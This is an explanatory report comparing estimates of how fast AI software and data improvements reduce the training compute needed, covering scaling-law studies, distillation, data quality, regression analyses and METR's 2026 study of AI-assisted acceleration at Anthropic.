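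A similar calculation works with METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to estimate how the horizon depends on compute when software stays the same. They found that the logarithm of the horizon rises 0.454 times as fast as the logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Software progress is whatever growth in the horizon remains unexplained:

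software growth = horizon growth / 0.454 − compute growth

All three growth rates are natural logs of yearly growth factors. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows at 1.19 a year, and compute that grows 4x a year grows at 1.39. The formula gives 1.19 / 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or about 3.4x a year. Whitfill and his coauthors got 3.5x from their actual data, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. They advise caution because the 0.454 comes from only two model families.

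### The estimates compared

Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and added his own best guess, which includes post-training.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Annual fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pretraining | Formula for loss | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | Formula for time horizon | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95%) |
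| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Formula for capability | 6x | 1x to 50x (across Llama families) |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Fixed capability | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x (80%, around his overall guess of 20x) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Earlier studies | Judgment | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Training compute for frontier models has grown about 5x a year, so software contributes more than compute only if its rate is above 5x a year. Because every interval in the table includes 5x, none of these studies can settle which contributed more.

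Even these intervals may be too narrow, because most of them cover only the uncertainty within one method. Two of the alternative fits in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, drawing on the same collection of benchmark scores, gave 95% intervals of 2.6x to 4.8x and 7x to 40x, which don't overlap. They also lead to opposite conclusions about whether compute or software contributed more.

Compounded over the three years after GPT-4, Ho's interval implies that matching the model could take anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a difference of more than 15,000 times.

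### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data, since researchers have to leave out closed models or rely on rough estimates of their compute. Scher tested how much each model affected the estimated rate by dropping models one at a time. At a minimum score of 10, where only three models were on the line, dropping one could change the rate from 70x a year to 1.2x or 10,000,000x.

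The studies also cover different periods. The 2024 paper's data ends in 2023, before reasoning models existed. METR's time horizon has grown 40% faster since October 2024. Using that faster growth in the example above, with everything else unchanged, raises the result from 3.4x to about 10x a year. The studies based on recent models could therefore be right about recent years even if 3x was right for the decade before.

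Post-training complicates the comparison further. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out in 2024. The later studies capture some of its benefits because they use the scores of finished models, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining. If a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and the database doesn't count it, the improvement looks like pure software progress. Scher thinks this matters little for most models in his data, since he puts their post-training at under 10% of pretraining compute, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. There is very little evidence on post-training alone. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3x a year, but Epoch AI notes that it came with no reasoning.

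Longer answers cause a similar problem, because a model that reasons at length scores higher by using more inference compute. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, an eleventh of the older one's compute. That works out to a saving of about 47x a year. But the newer model reasons before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's benchmarks. The two were about equally capable before post-training, so the elevenfold saving seems to be real. The newer model's lead in the final scores is less impressive because it uses more compute per answer.

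Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on the benchmarks, which would make the models look better for their compute than they are in general use. To check this, Ho and colleagues compared estimates of each model's capability from benchmarks on which major developers publish their scores with estimates from benchmarks they don't report. The estimates from reported benchmarks were higher by only about two months of progress, a difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, but developers can train for a type of task without publishing a score on it.

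Scher's index also favors new models because it gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses tools and takes many steps, and hardly any developer was training for those in 2023. GPT-4 therefore scores low by 2025 standards, and later models can beat it with little compute. This may not matter to someone who wants to know how little compute a developer now needs to train a model for today's uses, but it exaggerates how fast the compute needed for GPT-4's original abilities has fallen.

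Nearly all of these estimates also assume that software saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found much smaller savings in small runs.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher calls what he measured "catch-up" progress. Suppose a company sets a new record with a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Catch-up efficiency determines how soon someone can match that model with 10²⁵ FLOP, while frontier efficiency determines how much better the company's next record could be if it again used only 10²⁶.

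Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, others can train smaller models on its outputs (distillation). They also know that the capability is achievable, and may have heard how the leader did it. The leader has none of these advantages. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a copy of the best one using less compute, but it can't produce a better model using the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

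This is why Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate and Scher kept them in. Both choices make sense. Scher wanted to know how quickly capabilities spread to people with less compute, who can use distillation, while Ho and colleagues wanted to know how compute relates to capability at the frontier. In practice, nobody outside the companies can reliably tell which models are distilled. Including distilled models made little difference to the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, which was then about 5x a year.

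Frontier efficiency, not catch-up efficiency, is what matters for whether software or compute drives the best models, but it's harder to observe. Measuring it directly would require training a model with 2023 methods and 2026 compute, which would be very expensive and commercially pointless. Researchers instead estimate what such a model would have achieved, using families of smaller models trained with one recipe. Estimates of 16x for catch-up and 6x for the frontier could both be right, because they measure different things.

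### What if some laboratories have better software?

The 2024 formula makes software quality depend only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly bias the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

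The bias could make the estimated rate of software progress too low or too high. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the formula counts gains from the methods as gains from the data, and the estimate is too low. But a company with very good methods may need less data to stay ahead. Models trained on less data then do surprisingly well, so data appears to have little effect, and the estimate is too high.

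Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a developer's software quality and the amount of data it used. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on his assumption about how much software quality varies between developers.

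He also found a hint that the bias makes progress look too fast. In experiments that keep software the same, the exponent for data is about 0.37, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, but the 2024 paper's fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute requirement would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, a fall of about 10% a year.

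Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the range of model sizes in its data. Anson Ho, its joint first author, nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A direct comparison suggests that the full correction goes too far. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, and Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, but it would be very hard to reconcile with a fall of only 10% a year in the compute needed.

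This problem affects the two-step method less because software is constant within each Llama generation. Whitfill would prefer to solve it with experiments in which researchers randomly assign the compute or the algorithms.

One critic raised a closely related objection, that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove Scher's result. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used a lot of compute on these models to make up for weaker methods. If so, the models were easy to beat, and how quickly others beat them shows little about how fast software was improving.

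Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The rates were also high at minimum scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model was on the line. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that removing two models had changed the average a lot.

Leaving out closed models is a harder problem to fix. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute, but Scher couldn't include it without a good estimate of its compute. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 would not have been the starting point, and the fall in compute at that level would look less steep. These objections weaken the headline figure of 60x much more than the median of 16x.

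Scher's and his critic's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Both forecast the least compute anyone would need by the end of September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The critic's was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold, though the critic expected even this smaller fall to overstate the rate of catch-up.

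## How much of the fall comes from new algorithms?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, training should become a million times more efficient in six years. Anson Ho, whose best guess is 10x, finds it hard to see how the changes developers actually made could add up to that much. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, but both are Transformers with fairly similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 does have newer versions of several components, and it activates only some of its parameters on each token (a design called a mixture of experts).

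In his review for Epoch AI, Ho offers two explanations and thinks both matter. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so developers can get more savings from an old invention just by scaling up. Much of the improvement may also come from better data.

### Savings that grow with scale

On a logarithmic chart of loss against training compute, a better method can shift the scaling-law line to the left without changing its slope, which is how people usually picture it. This saves the same proportion of compute in every run. A method can also make the line steeper, which saves a larger proportion in bigger runs.

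Suppose the removable part of the loss is A/C^a with the old method and B/C^b with the new one, where C is training compute. To match a new-method run, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

saving = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the saving is constant. If b is 50% larger than a, the saving grows as the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute has ten times the saving.

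In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for both kinds of improvement, asking which inventions could account for the 22,000x efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. By the standard formula, each run took only about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

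| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer | 1.17x |
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44x |
| Normalizing signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Simpler normalization formula | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x |
| Newer optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters | 1.87x |

Multiplying even these modest savings together overstates the total. Without the optimizer, they multiply to about 3.4x, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all those changes at once, the difference was only 1.33x. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap makes the modern engine look more important than it was.

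The team also trained Transformers and LSTMs at eight sizes each; the LSTM is the older network design. Old and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, but the LSTM improved clearly more slowly. The modern Transformer needed 6.3x less compute than the LSTM to match it at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26x less at around 3 × 10¹⁶.

They found one other improvement that depended strongly on scale, the change from Kaplan's balance between model size and data to Chinchilla's. They derived this result from formulas rather than training runs. Above the range Kaplan's team tested, the compute wasted by using Kaplan's balance grows with the size of the run.

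The efficiency gain since the LSTM is 21,400x when extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The switch to Transformers accounts for 846x and the Chinchilla correction for almost 10x. Everything else, including mixture of experts, multiplies the gain by less than 3. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent changes, make up 91% of the gain on a log scale.

### How far can small experiments be trusted?

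The LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extrapolated the results to about two million times more compute. That factor is 200 times larger than the one in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A rise from 6.3x to 26x over a 30-fold increase in compute means that the saving grows as about compute^0.42. At 10²³ FLOP, that gives

6.3 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

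The saving would be about 1,600x with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.42, and 63,000x with an exponent of 0.5. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their figures, raising the small-scale saving from 6.3x to 7.9x and lowering the total up to 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x. Other assumptions give totals from 485x to 35,860x.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They say better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. Earlier studies disagree about whether the network design changes the slope. One found that Transformers improve faster with scale in speech recognition, while another found little difference between designs in translation.

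At 2017 levels of compute, Gundlach's lines imply that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 91 (77 after the revision). Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 60 from published models, and a team at the University of Chicago estimated 20 to 50. These figures are close enough to make the basic finding plausible, but this comparison requires much less extrapolation than the estimate at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

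The Chicago team made a related distinction between compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which also help in small runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes the team's experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, where three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by about 3.5x. The team estimated from published results that compute-dependent methods cut it by 10x to 50x or more, with almost all of that reduction coming from the Transformer and its derivatives.

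Such methods are easy to overlook. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became valuable once models grew. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

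Josephson's team tested only one size of model, so it couldn't measure how its results change with size. One of its three methods, FlashAttention, saves time but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

A bigger problem with applying this to progress since GPT-4 is that the field had already made both of Gundlach's big changes before GPT-4 came out. Compared with an LSTM, a series of ever-larger modern Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year, even if nobody invents anything, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2x, which comes from mixture of experts. An ordinary Transformer is the right baseline for progress since GPT-4, and measured against it, the two changes explain almost none of that progress. Yet the compute needed to match a given model fell quickly between 2023 and 2025. Ho also points out that models recently improved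 for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by a saving that depends on larger runs.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress. In his experience in the field, few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect. The main ones he lists are reinforcement learning with checkable answers and mid-training (an extra stage between pretraining and post-training). He says both depend heavily on the dataset. He thinks most of the others, such as better optimizers and finer-grained mixtures of experts, had tiny effects compared with better data.

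According to Ho's summary of the rest of Millidge's evidence, developers have moved from messy web text to heavily processed and often synthetic (model-generated) data, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data-related costs. This spending is good evidence that data improves models, because companies are unlikely to pay so much for something useless, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

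A more direct test, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, appeared on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026. It compared GPT-2's training recipe with that of OLMo-2, a modern open model, and an old dataset with a new one. The old dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new one, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and comes from the whole internet, filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. Changing the data mattered more than changing the recipe, but the article warns against concluding that improvements to the models were unimportant. Both recipes are for Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch to Transformers, which mattered most in Gundlach's work. The datasets also differ in size as well as quality.

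Filtering alone probably doesn't explain the fastest estimates of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study whose authors claimed a 10x saving for their best dataset, but most of the common web datasets in it were within 3x of one another. To sustain progress of 10x a year, developers would need to find another 10x saving every year.

Distillation can save much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model and took only 3% as much compute to train. But somebody had to train BERT first, so the total was 103% of BERT's compute. Databases usually count only the small model's share, so a researcher using them would see a 33-fold improvement in software, even though much of that improvement came from the compute used to train the larger model.

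Steven Byrnes tried to put all the pieces together in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a recent project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost around $43,000, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests this breakdown:

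| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 33% |

Only the 600x and the hardware price trend come from measurements. Byrnes chose the other factors to show that his account could fit the total, and he says he isn't an expert. His breakdown is still plausible, and in it training data contributes more than any other factor, but not most of the gain.

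Byrnes also suspects that AI companies count some hardware gains as algorithmic. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed. It then buys many more chips, and communication between them cuts this to 40%, until its engineers bring the speed back to 60%. The engineers could fairly claim a 1.5x improvement from better programming, but anyone who also counts the new chips at 60% has counted that improvement twice. He thinks this may partly explain why Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year is so high.

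Millidge and Gundlach disagree less than they appear to, because Gundlach's team was explaining why loss on ordinary text fell. Carefully chosen training data may barely lower that loss but still make a model much better at math or programming, so the data explanation fits benchmark scores better than it fits loss. Ho isn't fully convinced even for benchmark scores, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

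### Does compute explain 80% to 90% of the frontier?

The strongest recent claim for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

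Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is its log-odds. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term is the "secret sauce" of the title, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to one model.

We can convert any of these terms into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term was 0.69 higher in the last third of the data than in the first, so matching a late-2024 model with early-2023 methods would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5). But the term was already 0.70 higher in the middle third, so all of this measured progress came between the first and middle thirds.

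Developers differed by even more. DeepSeek's models performed like small developers' models trained with 2.3x as much compute, and Microsoft's like those trained with about 60x as much. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Ho cites as a good example of what synthetic data can do. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41x more out of their compute than those at the 10th.

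Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. The compute used by the smallest such model fell 50-fold over the period, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made the Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with distillation, so the 50-fold figure also leaves out most of the compute needed to produce Minitron 4B.

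At the frontier, however, they concluded that compute dominates. They split the score of the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, into its components and attributed 77% of it to compute. For the best model in the last period, GPT-4.5, the share was 88%. These percentages describe the level of each score and not the improvement between them, so they depend on what amount of compute counts as zero. A separate calculation addresses the improvement:

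| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 |
| Total, as reported | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement because, in their data, the top model's training compute grew about 5,000x. But that figure is very doubtful. They put Llama 2 70B at 10^23.9 FLOP, which follows from Meta's published numbers. For GPT-4.5, they used an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

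The starting point is also odd. GPT-4 came out well inside the first period, with about 25 times Llama 2 70B's compute, yet it isn't that period's top model. Using GPT-4 as the baseline, or a lower estimate for GPT-4.5, changes the result a great deal:

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | Growth from Llama 2 70B | Contribution to log-odds | Growth from GPT-4 | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
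| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (LifeArchitect.ai) | 5,000x | 2.9 | 190x | 1.8 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (from its estimated cost) | 250x | 1.9 | 10x | 0.8 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI's database) | 80x | 1.5 | 3x | 0.4 |

With GPT-4 as the baseline and either of the lower estimates, compute contributes 0.4 to 0.8, about the same as the 0.7 from shared progress. (Correcting the data would also change the fitted equation somewhat, so these are rough figures.)

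The regression gives some reason to think that the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high. The model effect of −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did much worse for its compute than expected, relative to Llama 2 70B, as if it had used about 44 times as much compute as it needed. OpenAI may really have been that inefficient, but an overestimate of the compute would produce the same result, and 4 × 10²⁷ is 20 to 63 times the two lower estimates.

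Because the LifeArchitect.ai figures were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model of the last period, and compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the standard formula gives if all 671 billion of its parameters are active on every token, when only 37 billion are. The estimate from chip-hours is also much lower. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Josephson, compared with 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. If the chips ran at the same speed for both models, DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth of the figure in the regression.

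With this correction, compute grew only about 4x from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, and its contribution drops from 1.5 to about 0.5. The scores themselves, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply a total improvement of 1.8. Compute would then explain roughly a quarter of it. (The published table for this check doesn't add up either. Its components sum to 1.2, but it gives a total of 2.5.)

The choice of models matters too. The published coefficients imply very different rates of shared progress in different samples:

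| Sample | Log-odds gained from 10x compute | Shared progress, as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5x |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2x |
| The smaller 61 of these | 1.10 | 1.7x |
| The larger 61 of these | 0.47 | 51x |

The larger models from major developers are the closest to the frontier, and they show the smallest benefit from compute and by far the most shared progress. The 51x estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only 61 models, but it points in the opposite direction from the headline finding.

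This study's sample is too limited to settle what has driven progress since GPT-4. It excludes reasoning models, including o1, because the team had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The sample also ends in March 2025, before GPT-5 was released.

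### Why the shares depend on the order

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the benefit of extra compute had grown over time, as it would if new methods made the scaling line steeper. The estimated benefit of ten times more compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. If the rise is real, we can't neatly separate the progress due to compute from the progress due to methods.

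Gundlach's comparison illustrates the problem. Imagine a developer who moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10²³. By the rough extrapolation above, an LSTM would need 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer, so effective compute has grown 1.4 × 10¹² times. How much credit the new method gets depends on which change comes first:

| Order | Credit to the method | Credit to compute | Method's share (log scale) |
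|---|---|---|---|
| New method, then more compute | 6.3x | 2.2 × 10¹¹x | 7% |
| More compute, then new method | 14,000x | 10⁸x | 34% |

Both calculations are correct. One common way to reconcile them is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors, and here credits the new method with about 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this approach for image recognition and found that algorithms mattered roughly as much as compute. Mertens and colleagues used it on the differences between their 809 models and attributed 32% to compute, 14% to the developer and 47% to peculiarities of individual models.

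An average like this divides credit reasonably, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if one of the factors stopped growing. In the LSTM example, the new method alone would have brought a 6.3x gain, and more compute alone a 10⁸x gain. The remaining factor of about 2,200 required both.

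## Can progress speed up without faster growth in compute?

The estimates so far treat software progress as a steady rate of 3x or 10x a year. But the rate depends on how quickly researchers find and test improvements, and they now have capable AI systems to help them. If these systems help enough, AI could improve faster even if training compute grows no faster.

Until November 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could check whether progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. That month, METR published a study of Anthropic based on the company's internal data, and OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models. Both show a sharp speedup, but the explanations differ.

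### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to the German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they interviewed staff and saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for future models. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

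METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be from 1.3x to 3x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The main measurement behind this is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores have grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of progress at its old pace in one year.

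METR gives two reasons the 1.9x speed-up could be an overestimate. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. If the normal pace were 20% faster than Anthropic's earlier pace, for example, the speed-up would be 1.6x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic's compute may still have been growing, but multiplying compute by the same factor every year produces a steady pace of improvement. Compute could explain a faster pace only if that factor increased, and METR found that any such increase couldn't account for the speed-up.

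On December 4, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than three times as much compute as a model from about two years earlier. A few may have used much more, so the LessWrong guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 could still be right.

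If compute didn't speed up, software must have, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Assume that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute grew 5x a year both before and after October 2025. Then

new software rate = speed-up × (compute rate + old software rate) − compute rate

where each rate is the natural log of a yearly growth factor. If software efficiency used to grow 6x a year and overall progress sped up 1.9x, the new software rate is 1.9 × (1.61 + 1.79) − 1.61 = 4.85, or about 130x a year. Other starting points give:

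| Software progress before | After a 1.3x speed-up | After a 1.9x speed-up | After a 3x speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7x | 34x | 680x |
| 6x a year | 17x | 130x | 5,400x |
| 10x a year | 32x | 340x | 25,000x |

Most of these numbers are hard to believe as estimates of how much less training compute is needed. Either the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, or gaining a point on the index now takes less effective compute than it used to. The second is quite possible, because post-training and longer answers can both raise scores a lot with little extra compute. So a doubling on the index doesn't necessarily mean that the compute needed for a given capability is falling a hundredfold every year.

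### Why does the public trend look steadier?

The public index shows no doubling in the pace of progress. The frontier ECI score has risen about 15 points a year since its growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 the following September, a gain of 12 points in nine and a half months, or about 15 a year. If the pace had doubled, the September score would have been about 178. The interval around Gemini's score (roughly 152 to 158) allows a rate of 10 to 18 points a year, which is still well below 30. The two scores come from different editions of the index, but revisions would have to be very large to hide a doubling.

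Part of the explanation is that the public trend follows the best model from any company, while METR studied only one company. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by catching up. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140, though both came out in the same half-year. By September 2026, Anthropic's best public model was only two points behind OpenAI's on the public ECI.

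Anthropic had reported a 1.7x speed-up in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes unreleased models that METR could see. Anthropic finished training three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026.

The three internal models matter more than the change from 1.7x to 1.9x suggests. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic took one big step with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.) In the spring, skeptics suspected that Mythos was just a much larger model than earlier ones, and that later models would return to the old trend. A single step is hard to tell apart from a steeper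 line when there are only a few points after the change. The internal models add points after Mythos, and these continue along the steeper line.

Secrecy would flatten the public trend only if the delay before release kept growing, though. Epoch AI lists models by their public release dates, so if every company released its models four months after finishing them, the trend line would shift four months later and keep the same slope. To completely hide a doubling in the pace of progress, the delay would have to grow by about six months within a year, so that the models released that year showed only six months of the faster progress. A growing delay at Anthropic could explain some of the difference, but to explain it across the whole frontier, delays would have to be growing at OpenAI and Google too.

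The combined revenue of the leading AI companies can grow at an increasing rate even if each company grows at a constant rate. This matters because revenue is sometimes cited as a separate sign of faster progress, since customers pay more for better models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5x a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third.

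### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9x as fast as in the earlier period, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2x as fast as before, so using AI would make its overall progress about 1.6x as fast as it would otherwise be.

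Public information suggests that METR reached this conclusion largely by elimination. It first excluded compute as the explanation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic's use of AI grew over the same period, and METR judged that AI's contribution was growing too.

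Estimating one cause's effect by elimination is risky, because it attributes to that cause everything the others can't explain. Three or four ordinary breakthroughs together might raise the pace for a year, even though no single one would. METR also ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. AI assistants and the experiments they help with run on chips too, so the speed-up may depend on a lot of computing power that no training-compute figure includes.

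METR may have had good answers to these points, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Readers can see the 80% estimate but not most of the reasoning behind it. METR could publish its overall conclusions, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It admitted that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. The hidden evidence might not settle the matter either, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

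Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the redactions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

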